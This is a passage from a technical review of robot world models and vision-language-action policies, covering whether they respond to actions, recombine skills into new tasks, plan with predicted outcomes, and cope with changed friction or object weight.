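*PISA Experiments* (2025) trained video models further on simulated clips of falling objects, which improved their predictions for both simulated and real objects, though more for simulated ones. This tempers the more pessimistic reading of Kang and colleagues' results, since the right simulated data can correct some errors in predictions about real objects. The improvement doesn't show that the models learned a general law, and Zidan and colleagues conclude from a wider survey that video generators capture regularities without enforcing physical laws.

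### How a model comes to ignore the action

A planner needs a model that responds to proposed actions, and here the training data creates a further problem. Suppose that every demonstration starts with the robot's hand to the left of a block and moves it 1 cm to the right at each step. If x is the hand's position and a the action, the true rule is

x′ = x + a

but the rule x′ = x + 1 fits the demonstrations equally well, because a is always 1. When a planner asks about a step to the left (a = −1), the second rule still predicts a step to the right.

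Nam and colleagues show that this can happen with any dynamics. Let T(z, a) be the true next state and π_E(z) the action the expert takes in state z. The predictor

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π_E(z))

has zero error on the expert's data, although a doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It predicts what the expert would do next. Such a predictor can't be right in general, because if two actions lead to different results from the same state, a single prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

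Real experts vary their actions somewhat. If π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data by learning

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

which averages the possible results according to how often the demonstrator causes each one. Any variation gives the model some reason to use the action. If one step in ten goes left, the best prediction that ignores the action is x + 0.8, with an average squared error of 0.36, and using the action removes this error. The danger is therefore greatest in states where the expert nearly always does the same thing.

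### Eight new tasks from familiar parts

In October 2026, Nam and colleagues released AnyGoal, a benchmark that tests this problem with four simulated tasks. The models train only on the original tasks, and the new goals require familiar states and actions in unusual combinations:

| Training task | New task in free space | New task with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: go through a gap between two rooms to a target | TR-Route: follow a bent route | None |
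| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a target position | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the target to form a plus; Antigoal: push the block away from the target |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move the arm round the target box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

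Three checks compare each factor, such as the block's position or the action, with the training data. The first tests whether the new values lie within the trained range. The second measures their distance from the training average, allowing for correlations within the factor, and requires at least 95% of them to be closer to that average than the most distant 1% of training values. The third requires at least 95% of the new values to fall where training values are reasonably dense. Every factor passes, though one does so with only 95.4%.

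A joint check then measures how common the complete combinations were in training. For Push-T, each combination is a list of seven numbers that give the action, the agent's position, and the block's position and angle. Because the check measures rarity, some test combinations may still have occurred in training.

Cube-Diagonal is a debatable case of recombination. The positions, angles and gripper openings are all familiar, but Nam and colleagues acknowledge that gripping the edges instead of the faces creates a new kind of contact. A model may therefore need a rule it had no chance to learn.

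Five of the models they tested work from images: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, the Sensorimotor World Model, DriftWorld and IRASim. The Sensorimotor World Model is another JEPA, and it also learns to recover the action from two successive embeddings. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images, IRASim in a compressed form. Three further models receive the true state from the simulator, such as positions and angles, so they don't have to infer it from images. All eight use the planning method described earlier for LeWorldModel, executing 25 commands between plans and at most 50 per attempt. Each goal is a state from 25 steps later in a recording, so the test covers short pieces of a task.

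### From Push-T to Avoid-T

The following are the percentages of successful attempts. The last column gives the range for the three true-state models.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| Push-T | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
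| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Antigoal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
| Insert-Peg | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| Cube | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

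Avoid-T ought to be easier than Push-T because the agent only has to move through empty space. In the Push-T demonstrations, however, an agent far from the block nearly always heads towards it. LeWorldModel fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM from 74% to 11%. (IRASim's 0% is weak evidence because it hardly ever succeeded on Push-T either.)

Nam and colleagues use this example to illustrate a model that has learned the expert's habits, but their results suggest that this doesn't fully explain it. The true-state models trained on the same kind of biased demonstrations and succeeded in at least 99% of Avoid-T attempts, and one of them has the same type of predictor as LeWorldModel. The data therefore contained enough variation to learn how the agent moves, at least for a model that didn't have to work from images.

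When a model works from images, a familiar agent position and a familiar block position can together make an unfamiliar picture, which the encoder may encode incorrectly. The distances between embeddings may also be a poor measure of how close a plan comes to the goal. If moving the block changes the embedding much more than moving the agent does, a plan can score well even though it leaves the agent far from its goal.

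The Sensorimotor World Model is an exception, with 85% on both tasks. Its training penalises embeddings from which the action can't be recovered, which seems a sensible way to keep a model from ignoring the action. But it also differs from the others in using only one past observation. It fell to 32% on Stack-T, so the penalty doesn't solve the problem of contact.

### Free space and contact

The clearest result comes from the three true-state models, each tested on four new free-space tasks and four new contact tasks. Success fell in none of the 12 free-space comparisons and in all 12 contact comparisons. Average success dropped from 91% on Push-T to 64% on Stack-T, and from 72% on Insert-Peg to 20% on Extract-Peg. This fits the view that separate mechanisms recombine easily as long as objects don't touch.

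Some of the new contact tasks may also be inherently harder. The planner might fail to pull out a peg and carry it elsewhere even with a well-trained model. Training a model on Extract-Peg would help show how much of the drop comes from the task's difficulty, but Nam and colleagues trained their models only on the original tasks.

The prediction errors support the explanation based on dynamics, with some complications. The next table gives the squared error over five environment steps, divided by the error on the original task.

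| New task | Five image models | Three true-state models |
|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 0.01–1.08 | 0.01–1.03 |
| Avoid-T | 0.71–1.59 | 1.19–1.32 |
| Avoid-Peg | 1.01–6.83 | 0.08–1.45 |
| Cube-Hop | 1.19–84 | 0.06–30 |
| Stack-T | 1.36–8.01 | 70–476 |
| Antigoal | 1.09–4.79 | 13–52 |
| Extract-Peg | 1.09–4.43 | 3.55–54 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 0.97–5.83 | 0.58–1,026 |

The largest relative increases in error are partly due to tiny original errors. On Cube-Diagonal, one true-state model's error rose 940-fold, from 0.000056 to about 0.053, while another model's error fell from 0.052 to about 0.030. The second model looks robust only because it was already inaccurate on the original task. Both models succeeded in 19% of attempts.

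A model can plan poorly even when it is given the true state. On the original Cube task, the true-state models succeeded at most 30% of the time, while the Sensorimotor World Model reached 73%. The models differ in other ways, but Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned embedding can sometimes give the planner more useful distances than a list of positions and angles.

### Testing the response to other actions

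To find out whether a model uses the action it receives, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed and changed only the action. They used nine alternative actions per environment, all within the range of the training data, and computed

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

where a is the recorded action, a′ an alternative and φ the model's internal representation of the result. If S is zero, the model gives the same answer whatever the robot does.

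The score was lower where the demonstrations left little choice of action. In TwoRoom, demonstrators head for the gap between the rooms, and in Push-T they head for the block. The same pattern appeared where the arm carries a peg to its slot and where a gripper close to the table mostly moves vertically. These results match the derivation, but they don't prove that the predictions were wrong. Some actions have similar results, as when an agent is already against a wall. S also measures distances inside the network, which may shrink in one region without loss of accuracy. Comparing these distances with the true effects of the nine actions would be a stronger test.

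### Accurate predictions and poor plans

On TR-Route, DriftWorld's prediction error was about one hundredth of its TwoRoom error, yet its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. The Sensorimotor World Model's error rose 84-fold on Cube-Hop, but its success rate went from 73% to 75%. TR-Route is especially informative because only the agent moves and all its positions are familiar, so the images aren't new.

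Prediction error averages over everything in the picture or embedding, while a planner needs only the differences that matter to the goal. A model that leaves out a small agent can therefore have a low average error but still lead to poor plans. A model with a higher error can also plan successfully, because many routes through empty space lead to the same place and the planner has to find only one. Contact tasks usually allow fewer solutions, and in AnyGoal prediction error and planning success agreed more closely on those tasks.

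*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses world models to estimate how often three robot policies succeed, and compares the estimates with real results. With ten sampling steps, the estimates correlated with real success at 0.69 and 0.66 for two models trained with latent prediction, and at 0.61 for a model trained to reconstruct images. With two steps, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.60 for the first two models and 0.20 for the third. The first two models also ranked the policies correctly. The test covered only three policies and one training run, but the result suggests that developers should check a world model in the setting where they will use it.

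### Predicting where a world model will fail

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study predictions that look plausible but depart from what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and kept another ten for testing. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In *perceptual hallucination*, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. It may, for instance, reconstruct a new maze with the walls of a familiar one.
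- In *action-marginalised hallucination*, the prediction hardly depends on the action, which is the failure that Nam and colleagues derive.
- In *scene-diverging hallucination*, something physically impossible happens during a longer prediction, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Three warning signs of a bad prediction can be measured without knowing the correct answer. The first is how much the prediction changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes that image again. The second is how much the prediction shifts in the later steps of generation, and the third is how much predictions from different random noise differ. Fast scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each sign had a correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with the model's actual error. A robot could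 use these signs to stop before it acts on a bad prediction, though they have not yet been shown to work with real sensors.

Hansen and Wang argue that the main cause is poor coverage. In their data, the 20 longest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally reduced all three warning signs and improved predictions on the training tasks. However, it added no new scenes, and predictions on the ten unseen tasks hardly changed.

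They then collected 50 attempts at each new task in various ways and trained the model further. The first results column compares the model's predictions with repeating the last frame, in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. In the second column, a ratio near 1 means that giving the model the wrong actions makes little difference.

| New data | Prediction gain (dB) | Response to actions | Planning score (0 to 1) |
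|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | 2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

In the "curiosity" method, the robot carried out the actions whose predictions had the strongest warning signs. This method needed no expert and achieved about 90% of the expert's planning score. Random actions greatly improved the predictions but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang's explanation is that planning depends on a narrow set of states near the goal, which random behaviour may not reach. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

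Most of the initial failure on new tasks was perceptual. The model's squared error in reconstructing images was more than 100 times as high on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. Training only the motion predictor on random actions left the prediction gain at −11.29 dB, while training the image encoder as well raised it to 2.66 dB. The word "preventable" in the title needs some care, because the experiment shows quick adaptation to new tasks rather than generalisation without new data.

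*MEND* (2026) proposes a way to correct such errors while the model runs. The method finds the parts of a predicted scene that look suspicious and moves them towards valid ones, leaving the rest unchanged. It seems better suited to correcting a scene where an object disappears than one that looks ordinary but ignores the action.

### Strong Atari agents with weak world models

An agent can play well even if its world model is unreliable. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that alternate between playing the real game, updating a world model and practising inside it. The researchers then froze each world model and connected it to an independent policy trained in real Pong.

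The world models had produced consistent games with their own policies, but all five made visible errors with an independent policy. Balls and paddles disappeared, a ball reversed direction for no reason, and one model failed to respond properly to the controls. The game's rules were the same, but the new policy chose different actions, which led to different situations.

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, then had that policy play the real game. Scores range from −21 to 21.

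| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each agent comes from a single training run, but the problem extends beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, policies trained in frozen models did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because of the compute required.

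One explanation is that the world model needs to be accurate only near the agent's current behaviour. If it wrongly predicts the result of a new move, the agent tries the move in the real game and the next update corrects the model. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus didn't decline and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so continual correction explains only part of the gap.

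Another part of the problem seems to be that losing the small ball adds little to a model's training loss. Lu and colleagues added a loss for errors in the ball's region alone, and new policies trained on the frozen models' images gained 5.8 to 12.0 points in four of the five cases. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the same game scores to choose the weight of the extra loss. The best average score was still −1.0, and STORM, whose main fault was its poor response to actions, stayed at −21.

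A frozen model's estimate of a policy's score can also stay nearly the same while the real score falls. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) describes policies for simulated running and walking that were trained further against a frozen model. One policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while the model's estimate barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9. On average the estimates fell too, but by much less than the real scores, so the policies weren't simply exploiting overly optimistic predictions. Small audits (n = 2 and n = 4) detected none of these failures. At n = 8, they detected two thirds of the failures in the running task and none in the walking task.

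## Whether knowing how objects behave yields new multi-step solutions

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a closed drawer and close it again, but a block stands in front of the drawer. The robot has learned four actions: push the block aside, open the drawer, put the cube in, and close the drawer. No demonstration combined them. Of the 256 possible sequences of four actions (4⁴), only one works. A policy that copies demonstrations has no example to follow, but a robot that can predict what each action does to each object could simulate all 256 sequences and find the right one.

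In symbols, if f is the learned dynamics, the planner looks for actions a_1 to a_H such that

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) at every step, and G(s_{H+1}) = 1

where G is a test that returns 1 if the goal has been reached. None of this requires a demonstration of the whole task.

Researchers use "new task" for problems of very different difficulty. Sometimes the robot only has to join two known tasks, such as putting away the soup and then the sauce. Sometimes it has to reorder known steps, such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge after training only on the opposite direction. The drawer task is harder because the robot has to work out that it must move the block first, a step that the instruction "put the cube in the drawer" doesn't mention.

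### What a plan needs besides dynamics

A planner with a perfect dynamics model still needs a way to recognise success. LeWorldModel compares the predicted scene with a picture of the goal. This fails for the drawer, because a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the cube is inside. The goal test has to use some record of what happened earlier.

The planner also needs an efficient search. Simulating 256 sequences is easy, but longer plans have far too many, and real movements are continuous.

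Finally, errors must stay small over the whole plan. If each of five steps has an independent 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A 90% success rate for the whole plan requires about 98% per step. If the robot notices each failure and can retry once, it succeeds at 99% of the steps and 95% of the plans. This assumes that the first failure does no damage, which is reasonable for a missed grasp but not for a dropped glass. Real steps also aren't independent. For example, a mug left on the edge of a plate makes the next placement harder.

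### A planner that watches its own predictions

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) built a system with all of these parts. A vision-language model (VLM), Gemini 3.0 Flash, reads the instruction and proposes simple actions (move, rotate, grasp or release). For each movement, it marks the target in images from several cameras, and the system calculates the target's position in space. Software then works out where the robot's joints would be during the movement and draws them as a stick figure. The world model, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, receives the stick figures and recent camera images and generates a video of the result. Because the drawings already show how the arm will move, the world model mainly has to predict how objects respond.

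The VLM then checks the video for problems. If the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket, for example, the VLM raises the target position. The system then compares the corrected position with four others, each about half an object's width away, and sometimes tries other gripper angles. When a trained policy will do the grasping, the video also shows the predicted grasp. The VLM picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome.

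The search stays small because it covers target positions and not individual motor commands. If N candidates are spread over a region of radius h in d dimensions, the distance from the best position to the nearest candidate is roughly proportional to

h × N^(−1/d)

In two dimensions, halving this distance takes four times as many candidates. A sequence of 40 commands with seven numbers each has 280 dimensions, so halving the distance there would take 2²⁸⁰ times as many.

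Zhang and colleagues trained the system on short, single tasks from LIBERO-90, part of the LIBERO benchmark, then tested it on five tasks that each join two of the short ones. In a separate test with six tasks, they moved the target and other objects far from their training positions. For the two new simulated tasks, placing a can and stacking a cube, the system had no demonstrations or trained policy, only fixed routines for closing and opening the gripper. Its world model learned from 50 attempts that the VLM made on its own. On a real arm, the task was to put a green or purple can into a basket, and the world model had only ten recordings from that arm, all of failed attempts with the green can.

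The next table gives average success rates, with 50 attempts per simulated task and 20 per real one.

| Method | New layouts | Joined tasks | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Action Planner | 82.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Same planner without simulation | 37.7% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| DREAMSTEER | 10.7% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| SAILOR | 3.7% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
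| GPC-RANK | 2.7% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 1.7% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 0.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

SAILOR, GPC-RANK and DREAMSTEER use predicted outcomes to improve or choose among a trained policy's actions. For the new tasks, all the policies had trained further on the same exploratory attempts as the world model. Without that training, π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy never succeeded. The real-robot comparison puts the policies at a disadvantage, because ten failed attempts give them nothing useful to imitate.

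The system's results were fairly even across tasks. In new layouts, its success rate ranged from 66% for the ketchup to 90% for the salad dressing. π0.5 succeeded only with the chocolate pudding, in 10% of attempts, because the pudding had moved the least. The planner placed the simulated can in 80% of attempts and stacked the cube in 76%. On the real robot, it succeeded with 70% of the green cans and 60% of the purple ones.

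### Why π0.5 stops halfway

π0.5 usually completed the first half of a joined task and then barely moved. The individual skills weren't the problem, since it succeeded in 95.8% of the short tasks. If two such tasks in a row were independent, it should complete both about 92% of the time (0.958²), but it managed 9.6%.

The demonstrations don't include the movement between the tasks. A demonstration of "put the soup in the basket" ends with the gripper above the basket, and a demonstration of "put the sauce in the basket" starts with the gripper somewhere else and the basket empty. None shows an arm leaving a basket that already holds the soup to fetch the sauce. After placing the soup, π0.5 is therefore in a state where all its examples have ended. Zhang and colleagues had already removed idle actions from the demonstrations, so π0.5 can't simply have copied long pauses.

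π0.5 also had an instruction for each step, because a VLM split each joined task into its two halves and gave π0.5 the familiar wording of the second half as soon as the first was complete. π0.5 did reasonably well on only one joined task, scoring 44% on putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. After placing the bowl, the gripper is already near the drawer, so the untrained movement is short.

Knowing the dynamics doesn't fix this if the planner considers only the policy's own suggestions. SAILOR and GPC-RANK used the same world model and VLM judge but stayed below 17%. When every candidate involves almost no movement, even a perfect judge can't choose one that completes the task. SAILOR's random variations sometimes moved the gripper towards the second object, but rarely completed the task.

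### What the planner without simulation shows

The "same planner" in the table uses the same VLM, policy and controller, but carries out the proposed actions without predicting their results. Its instructions also included warnings about common mistakes. On joined tasks, it beat π0.5 by 32 points, and simulation added another 30. So about half of the gain came from using a language model to direct the arm to the next object, and the other half from checking the movement in a world model. Simulation contributed more in new layouts (44 of the 80 points gained) and on the real robot (55 of 65).

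The researchers also added the parts of the simulation one at a time:

| Joined task | π0.5 | Cosmos-Policy | Planner without simulation | With correction from one video | With local search too | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce in basket | 4% | 0% | 56% | 64% | 64% | 72% |
| Two mugs on two plates | 0% | 0% | 28% | 40% | 54% | 68% |
| Mug on plate, pudding beside it | 0% | 0% | 46% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
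| Soup and cream cheese in basket | 0% | 0% | 32% | 48% | 66% | 70% |
| Bowl in drawer, close drawer | 44% | 12% | 48% | not reported | not reported | 72% |

The full system also predicts what the trained policy will do from each candidate position. This helped most with the mugs, because it is hard to tell in advance which positions allow a successful grasp. For the cream cheese, local search found the right gripper angle, which the VLM could recognise in a picture but couldn't describe in words. The simulation therefore mostly improved the geometry of the movements. It didn't produce a new order of steps, because the prompt requires the VLM to follow the order in the instruction.

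A comparison with VLMPC, an older planning method, shows how much the search matters. VLMPC tests random variations of an action, and Zhang and colleagues gave it true simulator outcomes, so it had no prediction errors. With 16 samples, it succeeded in 46% of the joined tasks, hardly better than the planner without simulation. World Action Planner reached 72% with six samples and an imperfect world model. On the new tasks, however, VLMPC did almost as well as World Action Planner (76% against 78%).

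The world model's mistakes seem to have had little effect on the VLM's choices. In 50 groups of candidates per test, the VLM chose the same candidate whether it was given predicted or true outcomes 82% of the time for joined tasks, 90% for new layouts and 78% for new tasks. This is encouraging, but the VLM could have made the same bad choice both times.

Planning is slow. Predicting 20 frames, or one second of video, takes about 17 seconds on an A100 processor, and a local search takes two to three minutes. The system plans only at the start of each sub-task, so it could fail to detect an object that slips halfway through. Zhang and colleagues also designed the planning stages by hand.

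They support their approach with a theorem that makes the earlier "one rule serves many goals" argument precise. With K recorded attempts, a planner that knows the reward and explores for itself has a loss of order 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which the average loss is at least of order

min(H, H × S × C / K)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and C the number of tasks. The penalty grows with C because a demonstration of one task need not say anything about another. But the theorem guarantees an advantage for planning only when C exceeds roughly H⁴SA/ε, where A is the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss. With ten steps, 100 states, eight actions and an acceptable loss of 1, that is eight million tasks, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case bound, so planning may win much earlier, but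 the theorem doesn't explain a large gain after training on a few dozen tasks.

### Riemann-1.0 and recombined instructions

*Riemann-1.0* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination with a world-action model (WAM) trained on more than 200,000 hours of data, mostly video filmed from a person's viewpoint. The model predicts an action, then the resulting image. When it controls a robot, a real camera image replaces the predicted one, so it doesn't compare alternative plans before acting.

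The developers trained the model further on four real tasks, including stacking coloured cubes in a given order and putting dishes away. They then asked for combinations absent from that training, such as putting a red cube on a yellow plate. A harder version gave three placements in a fixed order, with a colour for each object and container. They also tested two tasks with unfamiliar objects. These are successes out of ten attempts:

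| Task | Riemann-1.0 | π0.5 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube into a bowl or onto a plate | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Several placements in a given order and colour | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubik's cube into a box | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Towel into a basin | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If each placement succeeds 80% of the time, three in a row succeed 51% of the time, close to the observed five out of ten. The order therefore may not have added much difficulty, and the lower score could come from having more chances to fail. This is only a rough check, because each task had ten attempts.

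The comparison isn't good evidence that predicting the future helps a robot recombine skills. On the two recombined tasks, Riemann-1.0, a WAM, succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5, a VLA, in nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. LingBot-VA, also a WAM, succeeded in only three. The models also differ in training data, and all the figures come from Riemann-1.0's developers.

Sun and colleagues also cite RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, where Riemann-1.0 succeeded in 56.0% of familiar composite tasks and 56.3% of "unseen" ones. The "unseen" tasks were absent from pretraining, but Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's 50 target tasks, including the "unseen" ones, before testing it. The result therefore shows that the model adapts well to these tasks, but not that it can solve them without training on them.

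### VLAs that recombine skills

The stall after the first sub-task might come from how VLAs are trained rather than from VLAs as such. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, trace some failures on new skill combinations to a shortcut like the one on LIBERO's Object tasks, where a policy can infer the task from the picture alone. Their method, CRAFT, counters this by pairing familiar scenes with different instructions. No recording shows the right movement for these pairs, so CRAFT takes guidance from other recordings of the same skill. It transfers a representation of the skill rather than the exact movements, which depend on where objects are. CRAFT improved success on new combinations in three VLAs and two simulated benchmarks, and on a real robot.

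Two other methods extend the training data to cover more combinations, in line with the coverage view. *AC-VLA* (2026) cuts demonstrations into sub-tasks and trains a policy on both the sub-tasks and the complete demonstrations. Keeping the complete demonstrations seems important, because they contain the transitions that π0.5 lacked in the LIBERO test. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng and Lu, 2026) generates artificial demonstrations of new combinations from existing tasks.

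Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5, made the most impressive claims of 2026. In *π0.7* (2026), the announcement of its newer VLA, the company claims the "first signs of compositional generalization". The accompanying paper, also titled *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model with about five billion parameters. Besides the instruction, its training prompts could include the current sub-task, ratings of the recording's speed and quality, and a picture of the scene at the end of the sub-task. The ratings let the model learn from failed and clumsy attempts without imitating them when prompted to perform well.

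A separate world model can generate the pictures while the robot runs, but π0.7 also works without them. On short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or spinning a desk fan, it did about equally well with and without the pictures. This is good evidence that a VLA can handle some new short tasks without an explicit world model. In general, *π0.7* (2026) reports success rates of 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% on familiar ones.

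The developers acknowledge they can't be sure these tasks were really new, because related skills may occur in the data under another label or as part of something else. They argue that this matters little in practice, since they want the robot to recombine familiar parts. That is a fair answer if the goal is a useful robot, but it doesn't establish whether the robot can solve problems outside its training.

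The robot did less well on longer tasks without help. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after some false starts. It did much better when a person gave instructions one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". After several such sessions, the developers trained a second model to give the instructions, and the robot then did the task by itself about as well as it had with a person. Teaching it this way saved people from having to steer the arm by hand, but a person still worked out the order of steps, and the second model learned it from those sessions.

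After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from the public DROID dataset. These recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test, so the robot probably did not simply copy them.

Another test had π0.7 move food from the microwave to the fridge, although its robot data only showed food moving the other way. The generated pictures were critical for success. This is some of the clearest evidence that a predictive model helps with reordering, although the model doesn't simulate alternative actions. It turns an instruction into a picture of the desired result, which the policy follows more reliably than words.

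π0.7 also found movements that suited an unfamiliar pairing of robot and task. The company had collected no laundry data on a large two-armed robot, the UR5e, but π0.7 folded shirts on it in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators who tried the same thing for the first time succeeded 80.6% of the time. On the smaller robot used for the training data, people often tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, whereas π0.7 held the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits its arms better. It had trained on other UR5e tasks, so the vertical grip itself may have been familiar.

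The training data seems to explain much of this flexibility. When the developers removed the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new short tasks fell much further than when they removed a random 20%. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company also credits the training recipe more than the architecture.

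### Who worked out the steps

Success on a "new" task is more informative when we know what was new about it and who supplied the plan:

| Result | What was new | Source of the step order |
|---|---|---|
| World Action Planner, joined tasks | The movement between two known tasks | The instruction |
| World Action Planner, real cans | A higher path over the basket's rim | The VLM |
| Riemann-1.0, cubes and plates | Pairings of objects and containers | The instruction |
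| π0.7, short tasks | Familiar kinds of movement on new objects | Hardly needed, since the tasks are short |
| π0.7, air fryer | A long task with an unfamiliar appliance | A person, then a model trained on that person's instructions |
| π0.7, microwave to fridge | The reverse of a familiar task | The instruction |

Most of these results show familiar skills on new objects or in a new order. The result with real cans comes closest to a new solution. All ten recorded attempts had failed, some because the can hit the rim. The system predicted the collision and moved the target higher, which gave it a path that worked. The change is small, but it came from predicting how objects behave, and the same planner succeeded only 10% of the time without that prediction.

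None of these systems had to discover a step like moving the block away from the drawer. Language models can work out sequences of steps they weren't told in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, so finding the right order may not be the hardest part. The AnyGoal results suggest that robots have more trouble predicting and controlling contact, and those errors compound when a plan involves several contacts.

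To test this directly, researchers could put the block in front of the drawer, give only the instruction "put the cube in the drawer", and exclude every demonstration of clearing an obstacle from the robot data. They could then compare a planner with a world model, the same planner without one, and a VLA trained on the same recordings. If the planner without a world model also moved the block, the idea of moving it would have come from the VLM's general knowledge, not from learned dynamics.

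## What happens when the physics changes or an adversary interferes

Most of the robot tests so far used the same dynamics in training and in use. If someone waxes the table, friction drops and the dynamics that a model has learned are wrong. If a ball starts rolling, the learned dynamics may still hold, but the robot's last observation of the ball is soon out of date. An adversary may look for situations that the network handles badly, without changing the physics or the timing.

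### A slippery table

Suppose a robot shoves a block and lets go. If the block leaves the gripper at speed v, it slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between block and table and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, the block slides about 13 cm on an ordinary table with μ = 0.4 and 51 cm on a waxed one with μ = 0.1. A world model trained only on the ordinary table predicts 13 cm in both cases if the two tables look the same.

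The model can also be very sure of this answer. A model that predicts probabilities learns, in effect,

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_μ p(s′ | s, a, μ) p(μ)

where p(μ) is how often each friction value occurred in training. If only one value occurred, the sum has one term, and the predicted distances vary as little as they did on the training table. Training several models on the same recordings and checking whether they agree doesn't help much, because they all learned from the same friction. The warning signs that Hansen and Wang found for world-model hallucination can't reveal the wax before the push either. The model receives the same image and the same action as on the ordinary table, so its prediction and its warning signs are the same too.

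Replanning after each push corrects some of these errors, but it can make others worse. Suppose every push moves the block k times as far as the model predicts, and let e_n be the remaining distance to the goal after n pushes. The planner always chooses a push that should cover exactly that distance, so

e_{n+1} = (1 − k) e_n

With k = 1.5, a block 10 cm from its goal overshoots by 5 cm, then by 2.5 cm in the other direction, and soon arrives. On the waxed table k is 4, so the block overshoots by 30 cm and then by 90 cm. Replanning works only if k is between 0 and 2. A rougher table causes less trouble, since each push falls short but still brings the block closer. Friction also matters less if the gripper stays in contact with the block and moves it slowly, because the block then stops when the gripper does.

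Changes in weight can cause more abrupt failures. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 at each of two fingers, a gripper needs about 3 newtons per finger to hold a 300-gram bowl and 6 newtons for a 600-gram one. A policy that always uses 4 newtons per finger lifts the first bowl and drops the second. This applies to both vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world-action models (WAMs) if the heavier bowl looks the same as the lighter one.

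Training on many tables would help a world model. The model still couldn't infer the friction before the first push, but it could predict a wide range of distances. If it also receives the recent history h, it can replace p(μ) with p(μ | h) after one push and predict the next one much better. A VLA with a memory of recent images could in principle learn the same adjustment without an explicit prediction.

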